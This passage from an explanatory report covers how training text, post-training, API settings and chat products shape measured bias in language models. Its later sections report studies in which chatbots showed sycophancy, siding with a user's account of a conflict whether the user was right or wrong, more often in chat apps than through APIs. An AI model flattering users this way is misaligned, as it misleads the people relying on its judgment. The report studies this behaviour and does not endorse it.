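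The models had broadly similar bias profiles. On StereoSet, the model trained only on Dolma scored 61.0% and the one trained only on DCLM-Baseline scored 61.9%. Three mixtures of the two scored 61.8%, 61.4% and 63.5%, with no steady trend as the share of DCLM-Baseline rose. The scores for these five recipes spanned 2.5 points, while those for the ten Pythia models, all trained on identical text, spanned 3.0 points on the same test. The Pythia models are smaller, so the comparison is rough, but the differences between recipes look no larger than those produced by chance alone. The study used one seed per recipe, so it can't separate the effect of the recipe from chance.

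Filtering also had no consistent effect. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for a mixture of RefinedWeb and other Common Crawl text, but lowered it by 1.9 points for DCLM-Baseline. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests.

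Models trained on DCLM-Baseline, C4 and RefinedWeb prefer stereotyped sentences about equally often, even though a classifier can tell DCLM-Baseline from either of the other two almost perfectly. The differences that the classifier detects evidently don't matter much for this kind of bias. This is the best evidence so far for the usual argument, at least for common stereotypes.

The study also looked for the stereotypes in the text. It used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

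PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

For each pair of sentences, the researchers compared how strongly the training text linked the group to the stereotyped word and to the opposite word. Models preferred the stereotype more strongly where their training text linked it more strongly to the group, even after allowing for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent before training and consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards in both OLMo 2 and Pythia. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the rise in bias occurred in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills. Models seem to learn stereotypes as they learn which words go together in English.

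### Political content in the training text

Political opinions are harder to trace, because a stance on welfare or migration involves more than a pair of words occurring together. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the pretraining text of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 (which was trained on RefinedWeb) and Pythia, and from the data AI2 used to post-train OLMo 3. Two language models then classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

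Most documents were neutral. In RefinedWeb, 3.1% leaned left and 1.4% leaned right, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Ratios in the other pretraining sets ranged from 1.7 to 2.6. The post-training sets contained less political content but were more lopsided, with 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in OLMo 3's instruction data. These ratios may be too low, since the classifiers missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in tests. The researchers also counted articles from news outlets of known leaning, which needs no classifier, and found a left-leaning tilt in RefinedWeb and in OLMo 3's pretraining data.

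Next they compared stances in the text with stances in the models on eight policy issues. They scored each dataset by subtracting the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it, then dividing by the total of the two. For the models, they took 239 statements from European voting advice websites, phrased each one 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version. The correlation between model and data stances averaged 0.88. It was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and about 0.91 for the OLMo 3 base model. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not significant, partly because that model gave many invalid answers.

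The pretraining sets also correlated strongly with one another (0.96 on average), although Ceron and colleagues had chosen models whose training datasets didn't overlap. Individual web pages may still appear in more than one set. If the text does shape a model's politics, this agreement strengthens the case for generalizing from one model to another.

But the agreement also makes the cause harder to establish. When all the datasets lean the same way, Falcon 2's answers would probably match Pythia's training text about as well as they match its own. A high correlation therefore can't show that a model took its stance from the text it learned from, and eight issues are a small sample. Ceron and colleagues describe the result as a correlation. Stronger evidence would come from changing the political content of the training text and retraining the model. In 2023 Feng and colleagues did a version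 of this by training models further on politically slanted text, and the models' stances shifted. This shows that text can change a model's politics, but not that ordinary web text produced the lean of today's chatbots.

### Biases that post-training adds or reverses

Other researchers attribute the political lean mainly to post-training. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B policy questions from a large survey of US voters, then placed the models on the same scale as the voters. On the 2022 questions, self-described strong Democrats averaged −3.1 and strong Republicans about 4.2.

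The base versions of Falcon and Qwen were near the centre, and Llama's was at −1.7. All three tuned versions were close to −2.75, almost level with the strong Democrats. Qwen had moved 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. The 2024 questions gave a similar result. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that base models were close to zero on its measure of political bias and that tuned versions were clearly to the left of them.

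This appears to contradict Ceron and colleagues, who found that the OLMo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as its tuned versions, though more weakly. Part of the disagreement is about how to read a base model's answers. A score near the centre can come from moderate answers, from strong answers that cancel out, or from answers that depend little on the question. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose the first option. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the OLMo base model answered "no" all 1,222 times.

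The three base models that Aldahoul and colleagues kept didn't have this problem, but they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. After tuning, their answers were much more consistent. Tuning could therefore have amplified a weak lean from the web text as well as adding one of its own. OLMo 3's lopsided instruction data suggests that both stages may push the same way. The comparison of base and tuned models shows that how strongly a finished chatbot leans depends heavily on post-training. Tuning can also make models avoid taking sides, as in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), where Gemma's neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1%.

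Hiring decisions are a clearer case of a bias that web text alone would not predict. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had 29 models choose between invented candidates in 177 occupations. The tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. They favoured Black candidates by 9%, whereas in past experiments human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones. Disabled candidates did slightly worse than others.

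Wang and colleagues compared ten of the tuned models with their base versions. Post-training increased the advantage of women by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the base models hardly responded to anything in the profiles, including qualifications. Post-training also raised the weight of qualifications by 235% to 352%, so much of the increase could simply reflect models learning to use the profiles. Even so, the advantages of women and Black candidates grew more than the weight of any qualification.

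The researchers looked for an explanation in the safety portion of OLMo 3's instruction data. Examples that argued for the equal standing of disabled people were 34% less common than similar examples about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This shortage fits the hiring results, but nobody has yet retrained the model on balanced data to see whether the penalty disappears.

The same tuning can make a model look fairer on one test and more biased on another. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked models and about 500 people in Germany to imagine being a landlord and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated transgender women 0.21 points lower than men who were not transgender. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.18 points lower and the tuned version 0.05 points higher, so tuning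 reversed the bias. But in Mistral, the base version already rated transgender women higher.

Weeber and colleagues then ran a question-answering test called BBQ. In its ambiguous questions the text doesn't say which of two people did something, and a positive score means that the model tends to pick the person who fits the stereotype. They write that base models are more biased on this test, but their scores show this only for Qwen:

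| | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 10.9 | 3.7 |

Some of the low base scores may come from guessing, since random answers don't favour stereotypes. Weeber and colleagues suggest that tuned models have learned to respond favourably when a prompt explicitly names a marginalised group, while the underlying stereotypes remain. This would explain why a tuned model can favour transgender applicants in one test and still choose stereotyped answers in another. They didn't train a model to test this suggestion.

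A bias caused by post-training isn't necessarily limited to one company's model. Every tuned model in the hiring study favoured women, including models from different developers, who may have trained them towards similar norms.

### What survives post-training

Post-training seems to change the overall level of a bias more easily than its pattern across groups or occupations. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed OLMo 3 through three stages of post-training. They asked each version for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender, and a second program classified the main character as a man or a woman.

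The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after a last stage of training on tasks with checkable answers. If half the base model's characters had been women, odds 3.14 times as high would mean about 76% were women. Some of the first increase might come from the prompt, because the base model continued a first-person text while the tuned versions received an instruction. This difference in prompts doesn't affect the later increases, though their margins of error overlap.

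The stereotypes remained despite this shift, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women and secretaries and nurses the most likely. Gadhia and colleagues also checked whether the instruction data could explain the rise in female characters. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in that data, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. So an auditor can't predict the effect of post-training just by counting men and women in the data.

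*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* also found little change with its sentence pairs. The smallest OLMo 2 model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 59.8% of CrowS-Pairs items before post-training and 59.7% afterwards. The rates for individual categories rose or fell by a few points, from 62.2% to 65.6% for gender and from 60.0% to 56.3% for race. In OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, gender stereotypes were on average the strongest, followed by those about professions and then race, both before and after post-training.

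The researchers also added noise to the word for the group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the model's original internal state at one point and measured how much of the preference returned. In a tuned model, restoring the base model's state brought back about as much of the preference as restoring the tuned model's own state. This suggests that post-training leaves the learned association largely intact.

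Chatbot users see a model's answers, however, not the probabilities it assigns to sentences. A tuned model can keep the association but give answers that don't reflect it, or overcorrect when a prompt names a group. This may be why studies of sentence pairs report little change from post-training while studies of hiring decisions report a lot.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also found that instruction tuning generally raised the expertise scores of models' answers but left demographic groups in much the same order, with exceptions such as one version of Gemma. Similarly, in Walker and Timoneda's abortion results, answers in both Polish and Swedish became more pro-choice while the gap between them stayed the same. An auditor who finds that one chatbot makes secretaries female far more often than carpenters therefore has fair grounds to expect the same order in another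 model, but not the same percentages, because those depend on post-training that the two companies may have done quite differently.

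## How default API settings change the measured bias

Two models with exactly the same bias can give different results in an audit, because settings affect how often a preference shows up in the answers. When a tester sends a prompt and sets nothing else, the provider fills in the rest:

| Setting | What it controls | If the caller sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | How random the choice of each word is | The provider or host picks a value, often 1 |
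| Top-p | Which unlikely words the model may not choose | Usually 1, which excludes nothing |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model works through before it answers | Depends on the model |
| System prompt | Instructions placed before the user's message | The caller's part is empty |
| Model name | Which version answers | A general name leads to whatever version the provider currently assigns to it |

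An empty system prompt doesn't guarantee that the model received no instructions, because commercial APIs can add system prompts and filters that the caller never sees (Temkit, 2026, *AMEL*).

### Current defaults, and settings that callers can no longer change

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) tested eight models at what they describe as default temperatures: 0.3 for Cohere's Command R models, 0.6 for Llama 3.1, 0.7 for GPT-4o and 1.0 for Gemini 1.5. The Llama figure was the default at SambaNova, the company that hosted the model, and another host could choose a different one. The GPT-4o figure is doubtful, because OpenAI's API reference gave 1 as the default for its chat models at the time. An auditor repeating such a study should send the temperature explicitly.

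AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default temperature of 1 and a range of 0 to 1 for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. According to Anthropic's documentation for its programming library, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 don't support setting top-p or top-k, a related setting that limits the choice to the *k* most likely words. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 also rejects any request with a non-default temperature.

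OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Opus 4.7 (OpenRouter, 2026). Requesting temperature 0 directly from Anthropic returns an error, but the same request through OpenRouter returns an ordinary answer at the default temperature, which a tester may unknowingly publish as a result at temperature 0.

OpenRouter also ignored its reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, although callers could control effort with the verbosity setting. Anyone who tried to compare effort levels on these models by changing only the ignored setting before that date was testing the same effort level each time.

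An auditor can't always give two models the same settings, even when both come from one company. Temkit turned reasoning off for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google's API required a minimum of 256 reasoning tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What temperature does to a choice between two answers

A language model gives each possible next token a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities. The temperature, *T*, divides the scores before the conversion:

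P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

This has the same effect as raising each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If a model chooses between two answers and picks one of them with probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

p_T = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Suppose the model gives its favoured answer 60% of the time at temperature 1, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. At 0.7 the odds become 1.5^(1/0.7), or about 1.78 to 1, which is 64%. At 0.3 they become 3.86 to 1, or 79%. As the temperature approaches 0, the share approaches 100%. Real systems come close to always giving the favoured answer at temperature 0 but may still vary, since Anthropic never guaranteed identical outputs at that setting.

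Here is the same calculation for other preferences, at the temperatures that Vo and colleagues used:

| Preference at 1.0 (Gemini 1.5) | At 0.7 (GPT-4o) | At 0.6 (Llama 3.1) | At 0.3 (Command R) | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | no preference |
| 55% | 57% | 58% | 66% | 100% |
| 60% | 64% | 66% | 79% | 100% |
| 70% | 77% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |

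An auditor using these settings could measure 60% for Gemini 1.5 and 79% for Command R and conclude that Command R was much more biased, even though the two models had the same preference. About 90 answers per model would usually be enough to make this false difference statistically significant. Detecting a difference between 60% and 64% would take roughly 2,300 answers per model, so small differences in temperature matter mainly in large audits.

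Temperature affects gaps between groups less predictably. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 60% chance of approving a loan application from a man and a 55% chance of approving an identical one from a woman. At 0.3 the rates are 79% and 66%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 13. At 0 the model approves everyone and the gap disappears. If the rates at temperature 1 are instead 55% for men and 45% for women, the gap grows from 10 points to 32 at 0.3, and at 0 the model approves every man and no woman. Testers often choose temperature 0 because it makes results easy to repeat, but it can hide a real gap or greatly enlarge a modest one.

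The formula also works in reverse. To convert a result from temperature *T* back to temperature 1, use

p = p_T^T / (p_T^T + (1 − p_T)^T)

This conversion turns a preference of 79% at temperature 0.3 back into 60% at temperature 1. A result of 100% at temperature 0 can't be converted, because any preference above 50% would have produced it.

### Where the formula stops applying

The formula applies to one choice of one token after one prompt, not to an average over many prompts. A model that gives answer A 60% of the time might lean slightly towards A on every question, or it might always give A on 60% of the questions and always give B on the rest. Lowering the temperature changes the result in the first case but not in the second. Auditors should therefore convert each prompt's result separately, which requires repeated answers to the same prompt.

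Changing the temperature can reverse the direction of a measured bias when there are several ways to word the same answer. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model begins its reply with "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 35% and "Not" 25%, so it says no 60% of the time. At 0.3 it says yes 54% of the time, and at 0 it always says yes, because "Yes" is the most likely single word. In longer texts such as stories and recommendation letters, temperature affects hundreds of word choices in turn, and no simple formula predicts the effect on the overall share of, say, female characters.

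A similar problem arises when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. By the time it answers, it may assign almost all the probability to one answer. Most of the variation between runs then comes from the reasoning text, where a different early step can lead to a different conclusion.

Top-p creates a sudden cut-off because the model keeps only the most likely tokens, up to the point where their combined probability reaches the chosen value. If top-p is 0.7 and one of two answers has a probability of 70%, the model always gives that answer. At 69%, it can still give the other one. Lowering top-p can therefore make a model give an answer every time when it would otherwise give it only most of the time, even if the tester leaves temperature at 1.

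### What experiments with temperature found

Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random digit 1,000 times at each of several temperatures. It answered 7 every time at temperature 0, about 70% of the time at their usual setting of 0.7, and about 40% of the time at 1.5. An unbiased choice would produce each digit 10% of the time. The temperature formula, extended to ten options, predicts at least 32% at 1.5, so the drop is roughly as expected. When asked to choose randomly between Trump and Biden, the model picked Biden almost every time at 0 and more than half the time even at 1.5.

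Other experiments found much smaller effects. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, studied how models choose between online tools that do the same job, such as five weather services. For each group of *K* equivalent tools they measured how far the model's choices were from an even split:

δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

where Pᵢ is the share of requests for which the model chose tool *i*. They calculated a second version for the tool's position in the list and averaged the two. As they raised the temperature of GPT-3.5 from 0 to 2, this average fell from about 0.350 to 0.285. The model mostly kept the same favourites but chose them less consistently. Raising top-p from 0.7 to 1.0 had almost no effect, lowering the score from about 0.346 to 0.340.

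In *FAIRGAMER*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models play video game characters who offered discounts to, divided resources among or competed against characters of different races, ages, nationalities and occupations. They varied the temperature only for DeepSeek-V3.2. Raising it from 0 to 1 improved the model's fairness score by at most about 5%, with the largest change in the competitive game. Their main experiment used a top-p of 0.7. If they kept that value while varying the temperature, it would have removed some of the randomness that a higher temperature adds, so temperature might have a larger effect at a top-p of 1.

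Yin and Huang (2025), in *DIF*, looked for a general pattern in eight open models. They gave each model 1,000 school maths problems and told it in the system prompt to embody an identity, such as "Asian American" or "Female American". Their bias measure is the average percentage difference between the number of correct answers with each identity and with a baseline prompt that says only "American". They convert it to a score on which 100 means no difference:

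DIF = 100 × (1 − √bias)

At each temperature they took three answers per question and used the most common one. The scores moved in different directions, as these three models show:

| Temperature | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76.9 | 70.1 | 79.8 |
| 0.4 | 75.0 | 68.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.6 | 53.5 | 72.2 | 87.1 |
| 0.8 | 62.6 | 74.5 | 76.8 |
| 1.0 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 80.1 |

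Yin and Huang saw no clear trend and attributed much of the variation to noise. Their measure also counts noise as bias, because it includes every difference from the baseline, whether up or down. When a higher temperature makes a model's answers less stable, the number of correct answers will vary between identities by chance, and the score will fall even if the model treats all identities alike. The score also uses a square root, which enlarges small differences. For Llama 3 8B, the score fell from 89.0 at temperature 0.2 to 80.8 at 1.0, but the average difference behind it rose only from 1.2% to 3.7%.

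Temkit studied whether a model's earlier verdicts in a conversation influence its next one. He also ran a small test of GPT-4.1 Nano on code reviews at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.07). The test covered only one model and one task, so it doesn't settle whether temperature has an effect.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In Temkit's main experiment, models gave the same verdict 96.9% of the time when he repeated a question at temperature 1. If a model already gives an answer 97% of the time, lowering the temperature can raise that share by at most 3 percentage points. A request for a random digit leaves far more room for change. Temperature is therefore likely to matter most for borderline cases, such as a choice between two equally qualified candidates, which make up most of many bias audits. The experiments give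 little reason to expect the same change in every model, so an auditor can't correct for temperature by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

### System prompts and earlier messages

The wording of the system prompt can matter more than temperature. In Yin and Huang's main test, where the models always output the most likely token, Llama 3.2 3B solved 302 problems with the baseline prompt, 210 as an "Asian American" assistant and 165 as a "Physically disabled American" one. Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, with 597 correct at baseline and between 584 and 599 for all the identities. To check whether any extra word would have the same effect, Yin and Huang replaced the identities with random strings of characters. Real identities caused significantly larger differences than random strings in four of the eight models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B.

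A result obtained with an unusual system prompt is therefore weak evidence about other models, and about the same model running without that prompt.

Even neutral changes of wording can alter the result. Blankenstein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three versions of their instructions. The model still favoured some tools over others, but in some groups the favoured tools changed. Shi and colleagues reworded their game instructions four ways without changing the rules, and DeepSeek's fairness scores varied by up to 10%, twice the largest effect of temperature.

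Instructions about fairness have a stronger and less even effect. When Shi and colleagues told DeepSeek to disregard race, age, nationality and occupation, its average fairness score rose from 77.9 to 83.6, but its score for offering equal discounts to people of different ages fell from 82.1 to 71.6. A company that adds such an instruction to its product could reduce one bias and increase another, and an audit run without the instruction would miss both changes.

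Earlier messages in a conversation also influence the answers. An API call normally starts a new conversation unless the caller includes previous messages, but some testers put many questions into one conversation to save money. Temkit asked 12 models for yes-or-no verdicts on code reviews, meals and comments from online forums. He compared their answers in a new conversation with their answers after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. The earlier verdicts changed a model's usual answer in 15.3% of cases and made "no" about 5 percentage points more likely on average, and the effect was as large after 5 verdicts as after 50.

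Vo and colleagues found that conversation history can also reduce a bias. When they asked GPT-4o for random choices in separate conversations, the most frequent option made up 77% of its answers on average. When they repeated the question 30 times in one conversation, so that the model's earlier choices were part of the input, the share fell to 29%. On questions about preferences it fell less, from 89% to 68%. An audit that runs all its questions in one conversation may find more or less bias than one that starts a new conversation for each question. Separate conversations are better for most audits, because the answers then can't depend on the order of the questions.

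### Reasoning effort

Many current models can reason before they answer, and providers let API users adjust how much. Most evidence on how reasoning affects bias comes from comparing reasoning models with other models, rather than from changing the setting on one model.

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight cognitive biases. They gave each model a resistance score, the share of its answers that did not show the bias. One bias was framing, where a model prefers a surgeon with an 83% success rate to one with an 11% death rate, although the second surgeon's patients survive more often. Another was overattribution, where a model blames someone's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain, such as irritability in a job interview.

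| | Framing | Overattribution | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.810 | 0.894 | 0.821 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 0.941 | 0.656 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.602 | 0.582 | 0.694 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.818 | 0.622 | 0.800 |

Knipper and colleagues concluded that reasoning models resist framing better but show no comparable gain on other biases. The two OpenAI models fit this conclusion. Their averages are almost identical, but o4-mini did better on framing and much worse on overattribution. QwQ-32B, however, also improved on several other biases. For example, its score on judging people by how well they match a stereotype rose from 0.401 to 0.587.

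Neither pair isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in training. The researchers also ran 24 of the models only at temperature 0.2 and one only at 1.0, because it accepted nothing lower. That model was presumably o4-mini, since OpenAI's reasoning models typically fix the temperature.

Temkit's results suggest that reasoning might sometimes increase the bias. Earlier verdicts influenced Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to reason, more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not (effect sizes of 0.27 and 0.18). He considers this tentative because usage limits left him with much less data for the Gemini models than for the others.

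An auditor can easily test directly whether effort level changes the measured bias by sending the same prompts to one model at its lowest, default and highest effort levels. Until someone has done this for the bias in question, a finding at low effort shouldn't be assumed to hold for the same model at high effort, let alone for a competitor's model.

### One model name, several versions

A model name in an API can refer to different versions over time. DeepSeek's name "deepseek-chat" always points to a current version, and three of the studies above used it. Blankenstein and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Shi and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2, and Temkit tested DeepSeek V4 Flash. Anyone who compared their results by model name would be comparing three different models.

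The model version can even change during a study. Blankenstein and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek's choices varied unusually between runs for some groups of tools, and found that DeepSeek had updated the model without notice before one of the later runs. They discarded the results and collected new ones from a single version. They caught the change only because they had repeated the experiment. A study with one run per prompt would have averaged the two versions' answers together, and the result would have described neither model.

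Dated version names reduce the risk that a model changes unnoticed during a study. When Temkit checked in May 2026, the name "gpt-5.2" pointed to a version dated 11 December 2025, which a tester could record. Anthropic's list of models showed no dated version for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, so he could not rule out a later change behind the same name. Without a dated version, an auditor can send a small fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the study and check whether the answers have shifted. An auditor comparing two models can also alternate between them throughout, so that an update to one doesn't look like a lasting difference between the two.

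### Provider defaults or matched settings

Default settings are the right choice for describing what developers get when they connect to a model and change nothing. This matters for estimating harm because many developers probably do that. But the result applies only to a particular service at a particular time, and it may no longer hold if the host changes its default temperature.

Matched settings are better for comparing models. If both models run at temperature 1 with the same system prompt, those two settings can't cause a difference between them. But matching doesn't make the models equally random. Post-training can make a model's answers much more consistent, as it did for the models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared, so one model at temperature 1 may vary as little as another at 0.3. This difference in consistency is part of how the models behave, so an auditor should leave it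 in the comparison.

An auditor should do both a run with matched settings and a run with default settings whenever the conclusion extends beyond the model tested. For the matched run, temperature 1 is the most practical choice, because it was Claude's documented default when callers could still set it, and some other models accept nothing lower. Top-p should be 1, each prompt should start a new conversation, and reasoning should be off or as low as every model allows. The default run uses the same prompts but leaves optional settings unset. If an API reports the probability of each possible answer, the auditor can use those probabilities for short answers and avoid much of the sampling noise.

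Suppose one chatbot favours men over women by 12 points at its default settings and another by 3. If a second run with matched settings gives 6 and 5, the models have similar biases, and most of the difference came from their settings. The auditor can report that the bias holds for both, but developers who use the first model's defaults will see more of it. If the matched run also gives 12 and 3, temperature and the other matched settings don't explain the difference. If the direction of the bias reverses between the two runs, the finding isn't stable enough to extend to a third model.

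One run is enough for narrower questions. A company checking its own product should use that product's exact settings, since no other configuration affects its customers. A researcher studying whether training text causes a bias can use matched settings alone. In either case, the report should list the host, the dates, the full system prompt, the model version that produced the answers, every setting sent, and any setting the service rejected or ignored.

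## Whether an API test describes the chatbot people use

Most people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through a website or app, while most researchers test the underlying models through an API. Suppose an auditor finds a bias through OpenAI's API and infers that the public encounters it in Gemini. That inference assumes that the bias appears in chatbot apps as well as APIs, and in Google's models as well as OpenAI's. Training on similar web text supports only the second assumption. A bias found through one company's API may well appear in another's, but the apps the public uses may behave differently.

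### What a chat product adds to the model

A chat product puts several layers between the user and the model:

| Part of the product | What it does | What an API caller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt | Gives the model the company's instructions on tone, format and sensitive topics | Usually only the instructions the caller writes |
| Router | Chooses which model answers | The model the caller names |
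| Memory and custom instructions | Add facts about the user, such as a name | Nothing, unless the caller adds it |
| Web search | Adds current web pages to the model's input | A search tool the caller can turn on, which may return different pages |
| Filters | Block or change some requests and answers | Sometimes weaker filters |

Differences between a chatbot and its API can create, remove or hide a bias. For example, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the chat versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated sensitive prompts, such as hate speech, more strictly than their APIs.

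Routing can send two versions of the same test question to different systems. ChatGPT has a health feature that switches on when it detects a personal health question, and OpenAI gives the models behind it extra training on health. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, manually selected this feature for 50 patients' questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight concerned someone else's health. An auditor who compared "my chest pain" with "my mother's chest pain" could therefore mistake a difference between two systems for a bias in one model.

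### Seven chatbots tested both ways

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far. It tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Six benchmarks, with 858 questions in total, covered general knowledge and reasoning. The other three used 200 questions from the social bias test BBQ, 200 expert factual questions, and 100 pairs of posts about personal conflicts.

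The researchers asked every question five times through each route between March and May 2026. Their software opened a new chat for each question, waited until every system was ready, and submitted the prompts within seconds of one another, so a model update was unlikely to affect only one route. They also turned off memory, chat history and tools. Gemini had no switch for web search, so they added an instruction not to search the web.

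All seven systems were less accurate in chat than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Answers were also more consistent through the API, where two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in chat.

The researchers then ranked the seven systems separately for each route. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were the same, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. It was as low as 0.07 for school maths, where all the systems scored nearly the same and small changes could reorder them, and as high as 0.96 for the factual questions, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%.

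On BBQ the correlation was 0.46. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | API | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1 | 93.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 94.2 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 94.0 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 84.0 |

GPT-5.4 ranked above GPT-5.3 through the API but below it in chat. GPT-5.3 moved from sixth place through the API to first in chat, while the other six models stayed in the same order.

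This reversal depends on very few questions. The two GPT models differed by 1.3 points through the API, which is fewer than three questions out of 200. When the researchers ran GPT-5.3 in chat from three separate accounts, it scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%, a spread about as large as the difference between the two models in chat. The sample also included only three questions about disability and two about religion, so it can't show whether bias against a particular group differs between the API and chat.

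A lower BBQ score does not necessarily mean more stereotyped answers. A wrong answer can follow the stereotype, go against it, or say that information is missing when the text supplies it. An auditor comparing bias between the API and the chatbot should count these three kinds of error separately.

The largest gaps between the API and chat were in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each test pair consisted of a post about a conflict in which the writer was in the right and a rewritten version in which the writer was in the wrong. A model counted as sycophantic if it took the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku avoided this in 72.6% of pairs through the API but only 44.2% in chat. The averages for all seven systems were 79.1% through the API and 67.2% in chat.

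*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* also found more sycophancy in chat than through the API for three of the four models it tested. But DeepSeek showed moral sycophancy 82.3% of the time through the API and 43.0% in chat, so an auditor can't estimate chat results by adding a fixed amount to API results.

### Why published prompts and matched settings did not close the gap

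If hidden instructions caused the gap, adding them to the API request should remove it. Copies of the companies' system prompts circulate publicly, and Wang and colleagues tried them on five of the systems. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

The prompts changed individual API scores, but often moved them away from the chat scores or past them. Claude Opus avoided sycophancy in 79.2% of pairs through the plain API and 68.1% in chat, but adding the prompt raised the API figure to 88.0%. For Gemini 3 Flash Fast, the prompt lowered the API figure from 85.8% to 55.9%, below the 66.8% in chat. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and they reproduce only one part of the product.

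The prompts worked better on BBQ, where the average gap for the five systems fell from 2.5 points to 1.4 and GPT-5.3 moved ahead of GPT-5.4, matching their order in chat. But Claude Sonnet's gap grew, and all these differences are small. A published system prompt is worth trying in a bias audit, as long as the auditor checks some of the results against the chat product.

Changing temperature, top-p and reasoning effort made little difference to four models' results on BBQ and a sentence-completion test. Temperature and top-p never changed accuracy significantly, and the largest difference between any two settings was 1.6 points. Reasoning effort had a significant effect in only one of eight cases. The models already answered these questions consistently, so the result may not hold for audits that rely on borderline choices.

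The API and the chat product may also run different versions of the model. Wang and colleagues matched each chatbot to the API model with the closest name, but companies generally don't disclose which version produced a chat answer. If a company used a differently tuned version in its app, no API prompt or setting would remove the gap. The 3.4 points therefore measure the difference between a chat product and its nearest API equivalent, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much of that difference comes from the model.

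### Longer conversations and web search

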